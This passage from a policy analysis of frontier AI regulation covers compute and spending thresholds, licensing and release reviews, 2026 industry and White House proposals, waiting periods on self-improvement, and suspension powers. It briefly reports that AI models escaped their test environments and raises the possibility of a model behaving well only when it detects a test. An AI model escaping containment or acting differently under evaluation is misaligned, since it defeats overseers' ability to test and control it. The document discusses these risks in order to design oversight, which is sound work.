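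A trigger must be more accurate when it imposes stricter duties. A rough one is good enough for a duty to publish a few facts, since a mistake does little harm. If the same trigger determined who may release a model, a false alarm could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. A legislature that makes the duties much stricter should therefore reconsider the trigger too.

### Staying just below the line

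Companies sometimes change their behaviour to avoid a threshold, and French labour law is the best-known case. Many duties, such as setting up a works council, have applied to firms with at least 50 employees. France has many firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

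The bulge below 50 employees is much smaller in payroll records than in tax data, which suggests that some of these firms kept growing but reported fewer employees than they had. Avoidance can therefore distort what a company does, what it reports, or both.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and data transfer speed. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which matched the computing performance of its A100 but fell below the transfer limit because it exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The government rewrote the limits a year later.

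There is no comparable evidence that developers keep training runs just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have an incentive to do this but offer no data. Avoidance would be hard to detect because few models are near each threshold and many companies don't publish their training compute. An outside estimate that could be off by a factor of two can't distinguish a model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

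Leading developers currently have little reason to avoid the state laws. The largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and the duties resemble what these developers already do voluntarily. Deliberately training a weaker model would usually cost far more. If the duties became much stricter, developers would probably start with cheaper methods, as some French firms seem to have done. They could leave failed runs out of the compute total or get more performance from reasoning at run time. These methods would keep a model below the threshold without making it safer.

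### Company, capability and combined triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The table applies this test and the existing ones to five invented cases.

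| Case | EU line: 10²⁵ FLOP | States' heavier duties: 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million revenue | Company test: $1 billion in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's main model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same company's distilled model, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Start-up with no sales and $3 billion in research spending, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with $2 billion in sales and $80 million in research spending, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No | No |
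| Small laboratory that matches the leaders with $200 million in research spending, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No |

The company test covers the distilled model and the start-up, which the state tests miss. The start-up matters because revenue measures past sales, and a company can raise and spend billions before it sells anything. The company test can also address dangers that do not come from any single model, such as a company's failure to protect its most valuable algorithms from theft.

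A company test loses little predictability, since most companies set research budgets in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the threshold to need fewer changes, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. But disputes would shift from how to count operations to how to account for spending. A company might claim that half its spending doesn't count because it went to chip design or a narrow image generator. The test also misses the small laboratory in the last row, a case that becomes more likely as training gets cheaper.

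Only a test of what the model can do would reliably catch that laboratory. If the law applied to any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon, the trigger would be much closer to the danger. But a developer couldn't know in advance whether the law would cover its model, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It could spend $500 million on training and only then learn that strict duties apply.

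Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought it under the law. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring every developer above some simple threshold to run the tests, so that skipping them is also a violation. The legislature would still need good tests, and experts disagree about how to measure some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive.

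It is even harder to predict whether a model will meet the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities, because the standard compares it with the most advanced models. Whether the law applies therefore depends partly on what competitors do. Suppose a developer starts training a model that would match today's leaders. If rivals release much better models before it finishes, the developer may be able to rebut the presumption of systemic risk, even though its own model is no less dangerous.

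The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to write a capability-based definition and update it regularly. This could make the definition more accurate, but developers would need to know how often it could change and how much warning they would get.

A law can also combine several measures. The state laws apply their heavier duties only if a developer meets both the compute and revenue tests, which exempts the retailer but also the start-up. A law that applied when either test was met would cover both companies, along with many others that met only one test. Requiring all the conditions produces fewer false alarms but more misses than requiring only one. Misses can be much more harmful than false alarms, as in the earlier example of an imperfect test, so the broader law makes sense if its duties cost little to comply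 with.

Legislatures can get much of the benefit of both numerical thresholds and tests by using them in sequence. A developer that crossed either a compute or a spending threshold would have to report and run published tests, and only the test results would trigger stricter duties. As with an if-then commitment, the developer would know before training whether it had to run the tests and what each result would mean. Small laboratories would be exempt unless these thresholds were quite low, which is practical only if the reporting and tests are cheap.

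### Letting the number change predictably

All these numbers will eventually need to change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, considering whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The criteria are sensible, but the department can only make recommendations. Legislators decide whether to change the numbers, as they do in New York and Illinois.

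California has twice considered letting officials update legal definitions by regulation. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition every year. An earlier version of the current law let the Attorney General adjust definitions, but legislators removed that power. LawAI had warned that updating mechanisms would probably be left out unless somebody championed them.

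A threshold that only the legislature can change is less likely to change often, but the eventual change can still be hard to foresee. Legislators may ignore an outdated threshold for five years and then replace it within weeks after an accident. The European Commission can act sooner because it can amend the threshold itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object, so developers should learn of a new threshold at least three months before it takes effect. That is short notice for a company that has already ordered chips for next year's training run.

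A statute could give developers longer notice by applying a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least a year after officials publish it. It could also limit how much the threshold may change at one review, for example by keeping it between half and double its previous value. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then know that the next review could not lower it enough to cover that run.

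Giving firms too much notice before a duty applies weakens protection. In 2019 France changed many of its size-based duties so that they apply only after a firm has stayed above the threshold for five consecutive years. This makes growth less risky for a small manufacturer, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Illinois's 90 days is a more suitable length for an audit, though a company may need longer to build strong security.

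The most predictable method is to write a formula into the law, so that anyone can calculate the threshold for a future year. But legislators first have to decide what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover only the companies at the frontier should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient.

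Advice to "keep the threshold up to date" could mean either of these aims, which quickly lead to very different numbers. Suppose that each year the largest training runs double in size and the compute needed for a given ability halves. A threshold that follows the frontier would rise from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 to 8 × 10²⁶ in 2029. Over the same period, a threshold that follows a fixed level of danger would fall from 10²⁶ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, which is 64 times lower than the one that follows the frontier.

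A law could use both a falling threshold and a rising one. The falling threshold would determine who has to report and run tests, and the rising one who has to pay for the most expensive measures, such as a yearly audit. A developer in 2026 could look up both thresholds for 2029 and plan accordingly.

The formula would still rest on guesses about technical progress, so officials would need to correct it at scheduled reviews, with limits on the size of each correction. Before the next review, a new training method could make a model dangerous even if it were far below either threshold. Officials could respond quickly only if they had the power to bring individual models under the rules, as the European Commission does. This would make developers below the thresholds a little less certain whether the rules will apply to them, but the legislature could limit that uncertainty by publishing which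 test results would justify using the power.

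## Licences, release reviews and waiting periods for frontier models

A developer whose model crosses a threshold usually has to test, report or publish something. Under a licensing system, it needs permission, and it may have spent a billion dollars before applying. The uncertainty this adds depends on the procedure. A law can require officials to refuse dangerous models and still specify what evidence developers must submit, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal.

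Proposals to license frontier models go back at least to 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and spread quickly, and that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model after release. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report what they were building, and enforce compliance. One option for enforcement was an agency that could punish violations. A stricter one was to require a licence before developers released a frontier model, and perhaps before they trained it. They left most of the procedure to later legislation.

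### From application to appeal

The table follows a model through a typical licensing process and marks where officials have to use their judgement.

| Stage | What happens | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The developer checks whether its model needs a licence. | Very little if the trigger is a number, much more if officials can add models |
| Application | The developer submits test results and a safety case. | When the file is complete enough for the review to begin |
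| Testing | Officials or outside testers examine the model. | Which tests to run and how hard to push the model |
| Decision | Officials compare the results with the legal standard. | How much risk is acceptable |
| Conditions | Officials may limit who can use the model and for what. | Which limits to impose and when to lift them |
| After release | The developer reports incidents and updates. | Whether an update needs a new licence, and whether to suspend the old one |
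| Appeal | A court or panel reviews the decision. | How far to defer to officials, and whether sales may continue in the meantime |

Administrative steps before and during a review can make a developer wait much longer than the official deadline. Suppose officials have 60 days to decide. They take 25 days to accept the file as complete, then stop the clock twice, for 20 days each time, while the developer answers questions. If they use all 60 days, they meet the deadline, but the developer waits 125 days.

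Testing a model involves judgement. A model that fails to plan a cyberattack on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth, or when a tester connects it to specialised software. Two competent testers can therefore disagree about the same model unless the law or the agency specifies how much time and which tools they should use.

A right to appeal a refusal is also more useful when courts decide quickly. A developer gains little from winning an appeal after a year if rivals overtake its model in six months.

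### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to a licence in June 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The third party could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. After the tests, the government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published a separate framework for frontier AI alongside the essay.

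Amodei previously favoured disclosure laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real risks. Amodei now thinks the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models have resolved that uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues recommended roughly this sequence, with detailed rules following once the dangers are clearer.

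Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also published plans that summer. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that they and Amodei all want independent tests before release and a single US-led body that sets standards, certifies compliance and restricts access to models it judges too dangerous. The three disagree about how much power Washington should have, and Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release.

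The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

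Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stricter law than the June proposal. It would require risk assessments, tests, audits, and evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could help build their successors, and let the government slow or block dangerous development. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

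| Proposal | What it demands | What triggers it | Who decides | Dates and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Safety standards and reporting, possibly a licence | Abilities that could seriously endanger the public | A supervisory or licensing agency | Left to later law |
| Amodei, June | Outside tests, strong security, a possible ban on release | A compute threshold | The government, after a third party's assessment | No review deadline |
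| Common ground of the three summer plans | Outside tests before release | Being among the most powerful models | One US-led standards body | No deadline among the shared points |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and an outside audit | Signing the accord | The company's board, with advice from auditors | Set later, for auditors and standards |
| Amodei, November | Tests, resident evaluators, a waiting period, possible blocks | For the wait, a much stronger model | The government, for blocks | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |

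None of these proposals includes a finished test, so the table has no column for published tests. The June essay comes closest because it names the four subjects the tests would cover. But "unacceptable" risk is a standard, in Kaplow's sense, until somebody publishes a score or procedure that defines it. Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a published definition would provide more of that protection than a general ban on favouritism.

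Amodei also warns that the June measures may not be enough for long. He says the government might need more aggressive powers if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, which could happen relatively soon. A developer who takes this warning seriously has to plan for stricter rules that could arrive at any time. A statute could reduce that uncertainty by specifying which test results would bring those rules into force.

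It also matters whether a federal law replaces state laws or adds to them. In a December reply to a critic on X, translated in the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网, 2026), Amodei wrote that federal rules should serve mainly as a minimum, so states could demand more. A single national maximum would be easier to predict, because a developer would have only one legislature to watch. But if Congress passed a weak law, states could not impose stricter rules. In this case there is a trade-off between predictability and protection, at least until Congress shows how strict its law would be.

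### A wait before the next model

The most unusual idea in the November outline is the waiting period. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to create a better one.

A developer can easily work out what a wait of known length would do to its schedule. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every 180 days, and each generation must then wait 75 days before work on the next can start. The cycle grows to 255 days, or 42% longer. If AI later cuts development to 30 days, the same wait extends the cycle to 105 days, three and a half times as long. (In practice the delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working.)

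A waiting period fixed by statute becomes stricter as AI research speeds up. Even if development took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The waiting period is an especially simple contingent rule, because it responds to the speed of research without anyone having to measure that speed.

The trigger is harder to predict. A statute would have to define "much stronger", and the obvious definition is easy to evade. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 10 points above its predecessor on a published test. A company whose current model scores 50 could then release models that score 58 and 66 without waiting for either, despite a total gain of 16 points. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. If that was the model that scored 50, the model that scored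 66 would have to wait.

It is also unclear what counts as helping. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a broad definition would cover nearly all internal use, though a narrow one might cover almost none. A law could instead regulate access by barring anyone from connecting the new model to the company's research code or training computers until the wait ended. Evaluators inside the company could check compliance from access logs and answer a developer's questions in days.

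Uncertainty about the trigger does limited harm because the wait is short. A developer that wrongly expects to be exempt is delayed by at most 90 days, whereas one that misjudges a licensing standard could be unable to release its model at all. The legislature could also drop the test of strength and apply the wait to every new model above a compute threshold. This would be both stricter and more predictable, though it would delay some models that are no better than their predecessors.

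The law should also specify what happens during the waiting period and how it ends. If nobody examines the model, the public gains only the delay. If the wait ends automatically, developers can plan around it, but officials cannot act on a worrying result without a separate power. If officials can extend the wait for as long as they like, it becomes in effect a licensing requirement with no deadline for a decision.

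Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation but considers short delays for safety tests a reasonable compromise. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a model can do internal research, because public use may not reveal what a model would do with a laboratory's own tools. Such a rule would also give companies an incentive to release models to the public sooner so that the required period starts earlier. A waiting period that begins with internal tests avoids that incentive.

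### Whether shared rules could save time

Some people argue that common rules would let the industry move faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri disputes the belief that countries must drop safety rules to win at AI. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies develop products, while doubt about liability can paralyse them.

Part of this argument is persuasive because AI companies compete with each other. Suppose two companies would each like to spend 60 more days on tests, but either would lose $600 million in sales to the other if it did so alone. Neither runs the tests. If a rule makes both of them wait, customers can't get a better model elsewhere, and most of those sales are only postponed. Each company can then run the extra tests at a much lower cost than if it waited alone. The gain shrinks if a foreign competitor doesn't have to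 wait, which is one reason Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls.

A release review speeds up development only if it prevents delays longer than the review itself. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a 30-day review would have delayed the model longer, even if it had prevented the suspension. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 before its launch, and it was still suspended. A review gives a developer little security unless approval also limits what officials can do afterwards.

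A delay that a company can plan for costs less than a surprise. Suppose each month of delay costs $300 million in lost profit, and the developer must book computers in advance to serve its customers, at $200 million a month. A review takes either one month or five, with equal odds, so the delay costs $900 million on average. The developer books computers from the end of the first month, and half the time they stand idle for four months, which adds an average of $400 million. The total is $1.3 billion. A review that always took four months would cost $1.2 billion, so the developer would prefer it even though it would give officials a month longer on average. The public would lose no protection.

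### The regulatory capture objection

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Leading companies may welcome a licensing requirement because it keeps competitors out.

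Fixed costs support Sacks's argument because they take a larger share of a small company's budget. If tests, lawyers and extra staff cost $20 million per application, each application would take 0.2% of the budget of a company with $10 billion to spend on research, but 10% of the budget of a laboratory with $200 million. The smaller laboratory may also have only one product to sell, so a six-month review could put it out of business. Leading companies would probably help write the tests too, since they employ many of the people who know how to design them, and the tests might then suit their own methods.

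Amodei's conduct gives some evidence both for and against the view that Anthropic wants a licence only to protect its position. A company with that aim would have little reason to let 50 states impose stricter rules. But 凤凰网 reports that an earlier Anthropic draft of a federal law leaked, and that Amodei admitted its clause overriding state laws was too broad. Motives don't settle whether a licence would serve the public, because a rule can do so even if its supporters profit from it, and a sincere proposal can still shut out competitors.

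The objection is much stronger against discretion than against strictness. If officials decide what "unacceptable" means one model at a time, companies that can afford a large staff in Washington have an advantage. Once published, a test that applies equally to everyone is harder to influence, though companies will still try to shape it beforehand. Smaller developers, customers and independent researchers should therefore be able to comment on drafts, and somebody without a stake in the result should choose the final version.

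Testers have conflicts of interest too. Lorica points out that banks paid the rating agencies that gave high grades to poor mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. An AI regulator could collect a levy from developers in proportion to their revenue and assign the testers itself. Developers could no longer choose a lenient tester, and the small laboratory would pay far less than $20 million for the same examination. This would weaken Sacks's objection while keeping the test just as rigorous. Exempting small companies altogether would reduce protection, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that built it.

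### What voluntary audits leave open

The accord's supporters think that voluntary standards can achieve much of this without a licence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The supporters' best argument is that developers understand their systems better than officials do and can change a control in days, whereas Congress might take years to correct a bad statute. A voluntary audit also gives no politician the power to punish a company for its opinions.

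Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but thinks that it leaves questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered. ("Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is another name for the same pledge, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, makes clear.)

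If a company fails its audit, the board committee is supposed to make sure that someone fixes the problem, but no outsider can stop a release in the meantime. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and self-police.

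It is also unclear what the auditors will measure. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work a month before the standards are settled. This delay is a minor problem if the standards turn out to be specific, but if they are vague, two auditors could approve very different levels of safety.

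Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI promised in the accord to prevent models from getting out of their test environments. All three had already disclosed incidents in which this happened. The disclosures show that companies sometimes report embarrassing failures, and also that these companies' own controls had failed.

The accord imposes few legal requirements, but future rules remain hard to predict. It acknowledges that the government may eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations, without specifying what event would prompt this. A developer cannot tell whether an audit system it pays for now will satisfy a later statute. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by promising to accept audits that meet a published standard, which would also give companies a reason to choose demanding auditors early.

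### Making a review predictable without making it easier

A legislature can remove much of the uncertainty about how officials will measure danger without changing the level it accepts. Publishing evidence standards helps most. An agency can publish the abilities it will test, the score that counts as a failure, the tools testers will use and the number of attempts a model gets. It can keep the individual questions secret so that developers cannot train a model to answer them.

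A longer test can also make the result both easier to foresee and more accurate. Suppose a model fails if it completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. One model would complete 17% of all such tasks in the long run, and should pass. Another would complete 23%, and should fail. This is what chance does to the results:

| Number of tasks in the test | Safer model wrongly fails | More dangerous model wrongly passes |
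|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 17% of the time | About 28% of the time |
| 1,000 | Less than 1% | About 1% |

The legal limit is 20% in both rows. With the longer test, the safer model's developer can be nearly certain of approval, and the public is much less likely to end up with the more dangerous model. The improvement would be smaller if many of the tasks were variations on the same one, and lengthening the test doesn't address dangers it leaves out. But it requires only more time and money, which a developer with a billion-dollar model can usually spare.

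Time limits on reviews can also help. The statute could give officials ten days to list everything missing from an application, after which the review starts. It could let them pause the review period once, for a fixed time, and require them to explain any further delay publicly. These rules don't oblige officials to approve anything, but they do require enough trained staff, because an understaffed agency will either miss its deadlines or rush its reviews. Lorica doubts that governments can hire enough experts, which is an argument for letting authorised private testers do part of the work.

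Written reasons for refusals are another inexpensive improvement. If officials explain that they refused a model because its safeguards failed against a particular kind of attack, its developer knows what to fix. Other developers can avoid the same mistake once the agency publishes a version without the dangerous details. A special panel with technical advisers could hear appeals within, say, 30 days. The refused model would stay off the market until the panel decided, so a fast appeal would not expose the public to more risk.

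### Where certainty costs protection

A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if officials miss it. If the model is then approved automatically, developers know the longest they will have to wait for a decision, but an overworked agency would approve models it had not finished examining. Suppose that finishing a review would take two more months and cost the developer $600 million, and would prevent $30 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. Automatic approval is better only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 2%. Few people would be confident that the chance was that low for a model with a new and powerful ability.

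If an application is refused whenever the agency misses its deadline, the public stays protected, but a slow agency hurts the developer. The legislature could choose a middle option, such as allowing a limited release to vetted customers once the deadline has passed. It could also grant automatic approval only to models that have already passed every test of dangerous abilities.

Developers would like officials to promise never to withdraw an approved model, but some dangers come to light only after release. A narrower promise would be easier to keep. For a year, officials could not withdraw a model merely because it failed a test introduced after its approval, but they could still act on evidence of serious danger. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so one year might cover most of a model's profitable life. Developers would still have to repair faults. Officials could approve a plan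 for routine updates along with the model, so that each update would not need a new application.

The hardest conflict concerns dangers that nobody foresaw. Amodei's June proposal limits the power to block a model to the four listed areas. This guards against political abuse and lets developers see in advance what might count against them, but any such list may have gaps. The White House accord from the same year mentions chemical threats, which the June list omits. Anderljung and colleagues gave unexpected abilities as one of their main reasons for regulating frontier models. If they were right, a government that can act only on listed dangers will eventually have to let an unlisted one unfold or misuse another law to stop it, as arguably happened in June 2026.

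An open-ended emergency power would close the gap, but officials could misuse it or panic. Whether it is worth having depends heavily on how long suspensions can last. Suppose one model in 500 has a danger that no published test covers, that officials would notice it in time, and that it would otherwise cause $50 billion of harm. The power to suspend models is then worth an average of $100 million per model. Suppose officials also wrongly suspend one model in 20, and each month off the market costs $300 million. If wrongful suspensions last a year, they cost an average of $180 million per model, and the public is better off without the power. If an appeal ends them within a month, they cost an average of at most $15 million per model.

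A law could allow suspension of a model on broad grounds but set a strict procedure for it. An official could suspend a model for 72 hours by stating in writing that it poses an immediate and serious danger. To continue the suspension for 30 days, the agency would have to show its evidence to the developer and to a judge with security clearance, in private if publication would help attackers. Any longer suspension would need the judge's approval, which the agency could seek again as new evidence arrived. If the developer can switch off the dangerous function separately, the order should cover only that function.

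Some trade-off remains even then. A real danger may take longer than 30 days to prove, particularly if the model behaves well whenever it detects a test. The legislature has to decide who bears the risk in such a case. Requiring the agency to prove danger before extending the suspension may let a harmful model return to the market, while requiring the developer to prove safety may keep a harmless one off it permanently. The law could put the burden on the agency for models that have passed every published test and on the developer for those that have not. Developers would then know before applying that passing every test would put the burden of proof on the agency.
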